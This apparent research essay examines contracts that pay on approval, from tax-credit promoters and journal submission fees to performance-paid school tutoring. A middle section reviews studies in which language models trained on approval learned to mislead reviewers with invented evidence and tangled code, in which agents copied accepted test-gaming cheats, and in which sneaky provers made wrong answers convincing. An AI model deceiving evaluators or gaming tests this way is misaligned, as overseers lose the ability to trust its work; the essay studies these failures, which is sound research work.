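An employer who filed a bad claim risked very little. For income tax, the IRS could charge a penalty of 20 percent of the excess amount claimed, but until July 2025 it could not do so for employment taxes, which this credit applied to. If the IRS caught a bad claim before paying, the only likely consequence was a refusal. IRS officials told GAO that promoters may have known about this gap and used it to persuade employers that they had nothing to lose.

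The volume of claims also weakened the checks. Most claims came on amended paper returns, which IRS staff had to process by hand. To clear them faster, the agency changed its policy on examining claims before paying. The Treasury's inspector general estimated that this change led to $2 billion in wrong payments, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA says IRS should review $42 billion in ERC claims*. The inspector general also recommended that the IRS consider reviewing nearly 185,000 claims. In September 2023 the IRS paused processing of new claims.

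Nobody knows how many of the approved claims were bad. The IRS never estimated improper payments, although GAO says the law required it to. By August 2024 the agency had disallowed 28,000 claims worth about $5 billion, according to Fox Rothschild's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act Changes Employee Retention Tax Credit Program*. That is less than 1% of the 5 million claims, mostly because the IRS had examined so few. Many employers who used a promoter were surely entitled to the money and might never have claimed it on their own.

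Covington's *Reconciliation Bill Affects Pending ERC Claims, Cracks Down on ERC Promoters* (2025) explains that in July 2025 Congress extended the 20 percent penalty to employment taxes, unless the employer had reasonable cause for the mistake. Promoters must now check that their clients are eligible and face a $1,000 penalty for each failure to do so. Those who help with false claims can lose $200,000 ($10,000 for an individual) or 75 percent of what they earned from this work, whichever is greater.

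The law sets a lower threshold for firms that charge a share of the refund. Such a firm counts as a promoter if these claims bring in more than 20 percent of its gross receipts. A firm with any other kind of fee counts only if the claims bring in more than half of its gross receipts, or more than 20 percent and over $500,000. So a firm that earns $300,000 of its $1 million from these claims is a promoter if it charges a percentage, but not if it charges a flat fee.

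Congress also barred the IRS from paying claims for the second half of 2021 that employers filed after January 31, 2024. The IRS (2025) confirms that this applies even to employers who met every condition. Covington notes that two equally deserving employers could get different results just because the IRS got to one of them sooner. The government had failed to sort good claims from bad at the start, and it ended up refusing some of both.

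### Cost, penalties and checking

Three conditions differ between the lawyers who refuse most callers and the promoters who went looking for more.

| | Cost of an attempt | Cost of failing | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contingency lawsuits | Often months of work, plus expenses | The lawyer's work goes unpaid | Usually an opponent's lawyer, sometimes a court |
| Papers sent to *Science* | Little, once the paper exists | Delay | Editors and reviewers, who accept about 7% |
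| Employee Retention Credit | An amended tax return | Until July 2025, usually nothing | The IRS, often lightly before payment |

*Science* checked closely and still got the extra submissions. Strict checking keeps out bad work, but it doesn't stop people from trying if the prize is large and an attempt costs almost nothing. It can also be hard to sustain, because more submissions leave less time for each. The IRS relaxed its checks under that pressure. Patent examiners may do the same without any change of policy, since Frakes and Wasserman found that they grant more applications when they have less time. When more bad work gets approved, people have more reason to submit it.

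A penalty for failure works differently. If the vendor loses an amount *K* whenever the evaluator rejects its work, the break-even chance becomes

(*c* + *K*) / (*F* + *K*)

For the vendor with a $2,000 fee and $100 costs, a penalty of $1,800 raises the break-even chance of passing from 5 percent back to 50 percent. Because the penalty falls only on failures, a vendor whose work is good expects to pay it one time in ten, or $180 on average. The penalty also stops endless resubmission, because any penalty above about $714 makes another attempt unprofitable once the vendor knows the work is bad.

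The 20 percent tax penalty falls on the employer, who is the client and may know much less about the rules than the promoter. This penalty makes clients warier of signing up. The new promoter penalties fall on the party that chooses which claims to file, but the IRS has to find a bad claim before it can impose either kind of penalty.

AI vendors differ on these conditions. Stripe's automatic submissions and success fee encourage merchants to contest more disputes, because they barely have to decide whether each one is worth contesting. A patent vendor like Fearn has more reason to be selective. If its refund includes the government fees, it loses that money on every refusal, and using AI doesn't reduce those fees.

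AI medical coding would be even more likely to produce a high volume of attempts if the vendor took a share of the revenue it added. Hospitals and doctors bill insurers using codes for each diagnosis and treatment, and codes for more serious conditions generally pay more. Software can search every patient's record for a better-paid code at almost no cost per record. Some of the codes it finds will be correct ones that a busy doctor left out. But a vendor that loses nothing when the insurer refuses a code would gain by proposing every arguable one. Higher billing wouldn't show whether the added codes were correct, so an insurer or auditor would have to compare a sample of them with the patients' records.

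### Caps and submission fees

An evaluator can also limit attempts directly. In September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, began limiting each researcher to six grant applications per calendar year. Some researchers had submitted large numbers of applications that AI tools might have written, and one had sent more than 40 in a single round.

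Under a cap of six applications a year, a researcher has to choose the best six, even if a seventh would cost nothing to write, because each weak application takes a place that a stronger one could have had. Resubmissions count towards the six, so the cap also limits repeat attempts. But it applies to researchers, not to the firms that help them, so a vendor with 1,000 clients could still submit 6,000 applications a year and collect payment on those that succeed.

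A cap on attempts per piece of work would be easier to justify. In the earlier example, reducing the limit from ten attempts to two lowers the approval rate for bad work from 97 to 51 percent, and for good work by only about one percentage point. A cap would block more good work where evaluators often reject it by mistake, or where most applicants need several rounds to fix honest faults.

Economics journals offer the most detailed evidence on submission fees. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, checked 500 leading journals and found that 113 charge authors just to submit. Of the 50 highest-ranked journals, 68 percent charge, against 2 percent of the 50 lowest. The median fee is $143. Among fees that Fourie could compare with 2019, 23 had risen and one had fallen. (AI agents collected the data, and a hand check of 29 records led to five corrections.)

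Fourie's model of an author's decision resembles the selection rule. If authors don't mind when they get paid, they submit when the chance of acceptance is above

(submission fee + cost of waiting) / (value of this journal − value of the next one)

A rejected paper can still go to the next journal, so the prize is only the difference in value between the first journal and the next. Suppose a top journal is worth $10,000 more to an author than the next one and the wait costs the author $500. With no fee, the paper is worth submitting if its chance of acceptance is above 5 percent. The median fee raises that threshold to only 6.4 percent. The wait raises the threshold more than the fee does here, and a fee of ordinary size has little effect when the prize is large.

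A fee collected only on acceptance deters submissions even less. It slightly reduces the value of success but adds no charge for trying, so if waiting for a decision has no downside, an author with any chance of acceptance will submit as long as the prize exceeds the fee. The same is true of a client who pays an AI service only if it succeeds.

Like the $1,800 penalty, an upfront fee of $900 would raise the earlier vendor's break-even chance to 50 percent. The fee is easier to collect because nobody has to chase failed applicants for money, but vendors with good work, whom the evaluator wants to hear from, would pay the full $900 every time, compared with an average of $180 under the penalty. The fee also deters whoever values the attempt least, and they may be poorer applicants rather than those with the weakest work. Of the journals Fourie checked, 88 waive or reduce their charges for authors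 in low-income countries.

Some authors deterred by a fee at one journal submit to another. If half of rejected authors try again each time and there are five journals, a paper that nobody accepts generates 1.94 submissions on average, or five if all of them try again. A fee at one journal reduces the total work of reviewing only if it makes some authors stop, try fewer journals or choose ones that use fewer reviewers. A fee at the USPTO would be less likely to send applicants to another office, because only the USPTO can grant an American patent.

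Early signs suggest that the number of economics papers is growing fastest where nobody restricts who can post. In the year to June 2026, the number on the open repository arXiv rose by about 32 percent, while the number in a series restricted to researchers affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research stayed roughly flat. Fourie cautions that posting a paper isn't the same as submitting it to a journal, and the figures don't show how much of the growth comes from AI.

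Under a pay-for-approval contract, the effect of a submission fee depends on who pays it. If the vendor pays and can't charge the fee to the client after a rejection, the vendor needs a higher chance of approval to break even. If the client pays regardless of the outcome, the vendor's calculation doesn't change, and the client has to decide whether the case is worth trying, usually on the vendor's advice.

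## What AI systems learn when they are trained on human approval

A vendor that submits thousands of pieces of work receives a decision on each, and it can use those decisions to improve its software. In experiments, training a language model on approval has sometimes improved its work and sometimes only made its mistakes harder to spot. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the model has the information it needs to do the task well and whether the evaluator can check the result. None of these experiments involved a vendor paid on approval, so they are evidence about AI training and behaviour rather than contracts.

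### How the fee reaches the model

The fee goes to the vendor, not the model. But the vendor earns more by using whichever version of its software gets the most approvals, and it has several ways to find that version.

The cheapest way for a vendor to raise its approval rate is to compare prompts, the written instructions a model works from. A vendor might write ten prompts for answering a patent examiner's objections, use each on 1,000 applications and keep the one with the highest approval rate. The vendor doesn't need to know why that prompt did best. The prompt might make the model search more carefully for earlier inventions, or make the weakest part of the argument easier to overlook.

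The vendor can also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) using only work that evaluators approved. With the evaluator from the earlier example, who approves 90 percent of good work and 30 percent of bad, 60 pieces in 100 pass and 15 of those are bad. The approved pieces are better on average than the full 100, so imitating them should improve the model. But the model also learns to imitate the 15 bad pieces, which are the ones the evaluator mistook for good work rather than a typical sample of bad work.

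Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses rejections as well as approvals. People rate a sample of a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A vendor could use evaluators' decisions in place of the ratings. Patent examiners' decisions take years, so a vendor in that field would probably train on predicted decisions, and its model could then exploit errors in the predictions as well as the examiners' weaknesses.

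With any of these methods, a vendor can end up selling persuasion without anyone having intended it.

### An experiment with known answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to an approval contract. The researchers trained models to win approval on tasks with known right answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

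In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the puzzle. Each puzzle had about 34 tests on average.

Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. They didn't have enough human ratings for programming, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each puzzle. They chose two because reviewers in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

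People then judged the answers the models gave to 250 questions per task before and after the training, without knowing which version had produced each answer. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

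| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | False approval rate | Reviewers' overall error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Under the first reward, reviewers' judgments were less accurate than coin tosses. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. The reviewers were still trying. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

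Reviewers' comments help explain why they approved more wrong answers. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing. It supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the reviewer cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also picked out real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer. It was less likely than the untrained model to argue for both answers at once, which had made the untrained model's errors easier to spot.

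The trained programming model's wrong programs had fewer clearly separated parts and more tangled logic. Reviewers who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their own tests, which it often passed. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58 percent of the official tests, but its structure was clear enough for the reviewer to find the mistake. The trained model's program for the same puzzle passed only 33 percent, but it passed all three tests that the reviewer wrote.

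For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on correctness, and people judged the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less than under approval training. The programming version of this comparison is more useful for approval contracts, because the main change was from rewarding the models for passing two easy tests to rewarding them for passing all the tests.

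When the model was trained to be right, human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the reading task, this model had no incentive to explain itself well, and its arguments often left reviewers unsure. A vendor paid on approval would therefore have earned more from the model trained on approval.

### A failure to replicate

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-ran part of the experiment and found serious faults in the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code gave the model only the first 482. By another model's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage. So the model in training usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model lacked the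 information to check its answers. In the re-run, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Training on the general reward now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

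Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real reviewers don't have time to check everything either. But their paper doesn't mention this.

The re-run covered only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human reviews. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code cut off about a third of the puzzles and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused reviewers. Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably inflated, but they don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

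Their findings badly weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. They don't change the results of the human reviews, in which people who had the full passage in front of them approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The reviewers had three minutes, but reading 5,000 tokens takes around a quarter of an hour.

Together, the two studies suggest that approval training goes wrong when an AI system cannot find the right answer, because it can then raise its reward only by sounding right. When the system had the passage, answering correctly was the better way to win approval. In the terms of the earlier model, improving quality had become easy enough to compete with persuasion.

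The effect of approval training may depend on what information a vendor's model can use. A model that assembles evidence for a card dispute may have the carrier's delivery records, and training could teach it to find and submit the right one. A model that drafts a patent application can't produce laboratory data that the inventor never collected, so training may only be able to improve the wording. A client could therefore find it useful to ask which records and databases the vendor's model can search.

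Patent examiners get about 20 hours per application, so they are less rushed than these reviewers, but they also have far more to search. Nobody has repeated the human part of the experiment with review times that long or with the much stronger models of 2026, which may be better at the tasks and at persuasion.

### Readers who can't check a claim

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used almost the same procedure as a vendor that fine-tunes on approved work. They had two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and told them to stay truthful. The model wrote two versions of each text, and another AI model simulated 20 readers who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model only on the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

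The table shows some results for the second method. The win rate is how often readers preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's, so 50 percent means no improvement.

| Model and task | Win rate after training | Texts with false or misleading claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
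| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm that El and Zou tested. Many of the increases were small in absolute terms, and disinformation in Llama's posts fell even as the posts became more popular. The abstract makes the results look more dramatic, partly because it pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales from one training method with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing from the other.

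The readers were simulated, but El and Zou also asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches. The human readers preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, close to the simulated result.

One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The simulated readers compared only the pitches, not the product descriptions, so an invented detail could win them over and was unlikely to count against the pitch. Unlike these readers, an examiner can look for contrary evidence.

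Current models are already very persuasive without this kind of training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On questions of British policy, the AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them beforehand. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

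The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limits also reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

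This is a reason for an evaluator to limit how much an applicant can submit. But the people in these experiments were members of the public forming an opinion, and a trained examiner who checks claims against documents may be much harder to sway.

The AI systems' effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That fading would offer little protection in a patent review, because the examiner has to be convinced only on the day of the decision.

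### Copying from a record of accepted work

A model can also pick up a forbidden way of winning approval without any training, by seeing that it worked. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction. The result matters to any vendor that guides its model by showing it past successes.

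Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Agents in teams could see a record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. A single sentence could also have a large effect. Of 68 lone agents told that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't told this. A vendor would be giving its model a similar instruction if it told the model that a job is finished once the examiner allows the claims.

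Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. In another, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. A vendor that finds bad work among its approved examples should therefore probably delete it rather than just mark it as bad.

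Deleting the record of an accepted cheat may be enough in many cases. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time.

In most of these experiments, an automated test rather than a person checked the code, and honest code could never pass, just as there was no honest way to win approval in Wen and colleagues' reading task. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The vendor's choice of model could matter as much as its fee, although a client may not know which model the vendor uses.

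### Training for work that people can check

Developers can also train models to produce work that is easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first shows that training for correctness alone can make work harder to check. A model trained only to get school maths problems right became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Reviewers limited to 45 seconds per solution took longer to check them and made more mistakes.

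Kirchner and colleagues' alternative is a game between two models that repeats over several rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
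3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and the next round begins.

Over the rounds of training, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, although that finding came from a pilot study with design flaws. The same training therefore also produces a model that is good at making wrong solutions look right, which is useful for testing evaluators but dangerous when used by a vendor paid only to convince them.

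Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. Of their set-ups, this is the closest to a simple success fee. With weaker verifiers, the prover learned to win high scores with mostly wrong answers. Retraining the verifier on a balanced mix of right and wrong answers generally made it harder to fool in the next round, and larger verifiers became robust sooner. An evaluator may keep up with persuasion in the same way, but only if someone tells it which of its approvals were mistakes.

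Training a model to make its work checkable can make it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that, on Kirchner and colleagues' maths problems, the model trained for checkable solutions reached about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for the one trained only to be right. Kim and Lee avoided most of this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution so that a weaker model could check it. Their pair of models was right 56.9 percent of the time, almost the same as the solver alone, while a single model trained to do both jobs reached 22.3 percent. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

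Under Kim and Lee's scoring rule, the second model lost points for making the solver's wrong answers convincing, whereas a vendor on a success fee would have been paid in full for them. But both this method and Kirchner and colleagues' require known right answers during training, and a vendor usually has only the evaluator's decisions.

Another approach is to let the evaluator hear both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. In each debate, two copies of the same AI model argued for opposite answers. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong, and the participant could ask it questions.

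| What people heard | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

With two answers to choose from, 57.6 percent is only a little better than guessing. The starting figures are low because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. Still, the debate helped, unlike the single adviser. A patent examiner is like someone with a single adviser, since only the applicant's side argues the case.

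Debate was less reliable when AI models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. An evaluator that lets AI make its decisions can't count on debate to correct the AI's mistakes.

Developers have also begun to use debate for training. Carro and colleagues cite two results from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) than standard training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

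### How an AI vendor differs from a human agent

Lawyers and consultants also learn what evaluators like, but they have far fewer cases to learn from. Suppose an attorney tries a new style of argument on 50 applications and uses the old style on another 50. If about 60 percent of applications succeed, luck alone could easily produce a gap of 10 points between the two groups, so the attorney could not detect a trick that adds three points. If a vendor compares two groups of 10,000, luck would rarely produce a gap of more than 1.5 points, so the vendor could detect the same trick. The vendor can find small genuine improvements in the same way.

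A vendor can also change its work for every other client based on what it learns from one client's file. An attorney's tactics spread slowly, through colleagues and trainees, but a software update can reach every file at once. If the update includes a misleading tactic, the same fault will appear in thousands of applications. That could do more damage than one dishonest attorney, but it could also be easier to detect and correct. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, warned in August 2026 that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

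A human agent who misleads an evaluator may also lose the right to practise, as Bender did after pursuing hundreds of design patents for American Inventors Corporation. A model has no licence, though in patent work the practitioner who signs the application has one and could lose it. But one person who signs thousands of AI drafts can't look closely at each. Where the work needs no licence, as with card disputes or grant applications, the vendor risks only its contracts, its reputation and legal claims.

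It may also be hard to show that anyone at the vendor meant to mislead. Unlike an attorney who invents evidence, a vendor that keeps whichever prompt gets the most approvals may not know that the prompt works by hiding weaknesses, and it has little financial reason to find out.

AI systems are easier to test than attorneys, however, because nobody can ask an attorney to argue the same case 1,000 times. A client or evaluator could give a vendor's system 100 inventions already known to be old and count how many it describes as new.

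## Exam scores: private firms and AI tutors paid by results

No one can argue for an answer on a multiple-choice exam the way a patent vendor can respond to an examiner's objections. Every pupil gets the same questions, written in advance, and a machine marks the answers.

An exam is also vulnerable because it covers only a small part of a subject, so the score is a good guide to what pupils know only if the questions are a fair sample. A tutor paid by the score can teach only the sampled material. The score then rises by much more than the pupil's knowledge, and the excess is persuasion in the sense used here.

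American school districts have twice tried paying private firms based on pupils' test scores, first around 1970 and again since the pandemic. The early contracts are evidence about AI vendors only by analogy, but some of the recent ones cover AI tutors.

### Teaching the sample

Suppose a maths course has 100 skills and the exam tests 20 of them. A pupil has mastered 50 skills, including 10 of those on the exam, and a tutor has time to teach 10 more skills.

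| What the tutor teaches | Skills mastered | Score on the exam | Score on a second exam, on 20 of the other 80 skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Ten skills from across the course | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| The ten missing skills that are on the exam | 60 | 100% | 50% |
| Just the answers to those ten questions | 50 | 100% | 50% |

Teaching the answers takes the least time and earns the tutor as much as any other method, but the pupil learns no maths. The second exam reveals this, provided the tutor can't predict its questions.

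A tutor can teach to the test without a stolen exam paper, because many exams cover similar topics in a similar format every year. An AI vendor with thousands of pupils could find the exercises that raise scores the most without knowing whether they teach maths or only how to pass the exam. A patent vendor could do the same with prompts.

*The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that teaching to a test does little harm if the test covers the whole curriculum. Even then, pupils may learn to answer questions only in the form they have practised. In an experiment the article describes, pupils practised a task in one order, and those tested in the reverse order scored 35 to 50 percentile points lower.

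### Texarkana

In the autumn of 1969, the school system in Texarkana, Arkansas, hired a private firm, Dorsett Educational Systems, for a programme meant to reduce dropouts. The federal government provided most of the money. Dorsett's pay depended on raising pupils' achievement by more than a guaranteed minimum of one grade level, which is roughly what an average pupil gains in a year.

The first reports, in early 1970, were good. They fell into doubt when people learned that Dorsett's lessons had included questions from the tests that determined its pay. In a 1973 audit, *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment*, GAO called this "teaching to the tests".

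By then the early reports had already impressed officials in Washington, and they prompted the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), the federal anti-poverty agency, to launch a much larger experiment. Hall and Stucker (1971), in *Performance Contracting in Education*, counted nearly 100 school districts that had used such contracts for reading and maths.

### Six firms and 18 school districts

OEO's experiment ran for the 1970–71 school year and cost about $6 million. Six firms each worked in three districts, teaching reading and maths to poor children who were well behind in both subjects. About 27,000 pupils in grades 1 to 3 and 7 to 9 took part, including those in comparison groups.

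Up to three-quarters of each firm's fee depended on how much pupils improved between tests at the start and end of the year. One firm guaranteed a gain of 1.5 grade levels for its older pupils. It earned $82.50 per subject for each pupil who gained that much, plus $15 for every further tenth of a grade level.

| Gain in reading | Gain in maths | Firm's pay for the pupil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | $0 |
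| 1.5 | 1.4 | $82.50 |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | $285 |

These terms rewarded luck as well as teaching. A pupil who has a bad day at the first test and a good day at the second appears to have learned a lot. The firm collected for such pupils and paid nothing back for those with the opposite luck. Suppose every pupil really gained 0.8 of a grade level, and test errors gave the measured gains a standard deviation of 0.7. About 16 percent of pupils would then appear to have gained 1.5 or more. The firm would earn roughly $20 per pupil in each subject, although no pupil had met the guarantee.

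The first round of testing was prone to such errors. In one district, some pupils slept through much of the test or marked answers at random. In another, the monitor reported "mass confusion" and widespread cheating, and the pupils had to retake the test. Conditions were much better at the end of the year, which would have made progress look greater than it was. In two districts, the firms' teachers also offered younger pupils rewards for behaving well and working hard during the final test, and in one they handed out sweets. The rewards may have made the final scores more accurate, but they also inflated the gains unless pupils were offered similar rewards at the first test.

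OEO took precautions against another Texarkana. It used one test to decide how much the firms earned and a separate one to judge whether the teaching worked. Most grades had three different payment tests, and each pupil took one at random, so a firm that coached pupils for one test would have gained little from the two-thirds of pupils who took the others. One contractor removed the publishers' names from the tests, and another checked the firms' lessons for test questions.

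The remaining quarter of the fee had no such protection. It depended on five shorter tests during the year, and one firm could earn $10.50 for each one a pupil passed. The firms were supposed to submit three times as many questions as the tests needed. An outside contractor would check the questions, and the districts would pick a third of them at random. There wasn't time for any of this, so the firms wrote the tests themselves and gave them or helped to give them. At one firm, individual teachers wrote them. Pupils in grades 7 to 9 failed 8 percent of their maths tests in one district and 70 percent in another. OEO couldn't tell whether the teaching or the tests explained the difference.

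### What the experiment found

In June 1972 OEO concluded that the firms had done no better than ordinary schools. Over the year, the firms' pupils gained 0.3 to 0.9 of a grade level in reading, depending on the grade, and 0.4 to 0.8 in maths. Their average gain differed from the comparison group's by at most 0.2 in every grade and subject.

GAO thought the experiment left the question unanswered. OEO had planned to assign schools at random but instead gave the firms the weakest schools and the weakest pupils in them. The comparison pupils started ahead in 56 percent of GAO's comparisons and behind in 8 percent. In ninth-grade reading, they started 0.8 of a grade level ahead. Pupils who start ahead also tend to progress faster.

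Nobody monitored the comparison schools, so their teachers could have taught to the tests too. Some comparison classes had more than twice as much teaching time. The firms also had a bad start. Teaching materials were incomplete in at least nine districts when school opened, and teachers went on strike in four. Four of the firms argued that it took them the first four months to get to where they would normally start in September.

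OEO also set a demanding standard for success. Four of the 12 differences in raw scores were statistically significant, but OEO dismissed them because none amounted to half a grade level. In third-grade reading, the comparison pupils gained 0.2 of a grade level over the year, so a firm's pupils would have had to gain more than three times as much to count as doing better.

GAO wrote that no known statistical method could reliably remove the bias from mismatched groups. Garfinkel and Gramlich (1973) disagreed in *A Statistical Analysis of the OEO Experiment in Educational Performance Contracting*. They adjusted statistically for both the imperfect matching and the errors in the first test, and concluded that the firms couldn't bring about "any great improvement".

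There is less conflict here than it seems, because a bias can hide a small benefit without being big enough to hide a large one. The early maths results also support Garfinkel and Gramlich. In grades 2 and 3, the two groups started within 0.1 of a grade level of each other, on average, and made identical gains. The averages could still conceal mismatches within districts, but if the firms had been much better than the schools, these results should have shown it.

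An exam can also miss benefits. Carpenter (1971), in *An Evaluation of Performance Contracting for HEW*, reviewed eight programmes for the RAND Corporation, including the one in Texarkana. Pupils in the programmes seemed more self-reliant, more mature and more interested in learning than those in regular classes. This impression comes from notes for a talk, so it can't count for much against test results. But if it was right, the firms earned nothing for these benefits.

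### What the firms were paid

Based on the payment tests, the firms had earned on average only 33 percent of what they could have. OEO then made several adjustments in their favour, adding about $845,000 for lost teaching time and about $172,000 by switching some grades to a contract that just covered costs. The firms' final pay was likely to be about $3.1 million, 71 percent of the original estimate. GAO found that the settled payments had little or no relation to what pupils had learned.

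OEO would have had trouble enforcing the original terms. It had let the firms draw up to 80 percent of the contract price in advance, about $3.25 million in total. With 33 percent of the main fee, the firms would have earned only about $2.2 million even if students had passed every shorter test, and would have owed back around $1 million. Only one firm obtained a bond guaranteeing repayment, and two didn't have enough assets to pledge instead.

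Testing pupils and analysing the results cost another $1.1 million, about 35 cents for every dollar paid to the firms. A vendor's own software can now test pupils for far less, but that again lets the vendor write the test that determines its pay.

### Today's outcomes-based contracts

School districts returned to paying vendors by results after the pandemic, mostly for tutoring and educational software, under the name outcomes-based contracting. The vendor usually gets a guaranteed base fee, and only the rest depends on results. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting is a nonprofit that promotes these contracts and helps districts write them. According to its *Our Impact* page, 46 contracts worth $28 million had been completed by 2025, with 42 percent of their value contingent on outcomes.

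States have started to encourage outcomes-based tutoring contracts. Michigan now requires one from any school that wants a share of a $50 million fund for online tutoring. In October 2026, four California districts joined a programme for these contracts, run with the state's education department, according to the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *4 California School Districts Join Statewide Cohort to Advance Outcomes Based Contracts* (2026).

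FutureEd's *Outcomes-based Tutoring Contracts Get Results, Save Money* gives the terms of two contracts. In one, Duval County, Florida, hired FEV Tutor to teach maths to struggling eighth-graders in three half-hour sessions a week. The county pays $800 for each pupil, plus bonuses of $530 for reaching a midyear growth target, $700 for an end-of-year target and $420 for a proficient score on the state exam.

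| Pupil's results | Duval pays |
| --- | --- |
| Misses the midyear target | $800 |
| Reaches the midyear target only | $1,330 |
| Reaches both growth targets | $2,030 |
| Reaches both and is proficient on the state exam | $2,450 |

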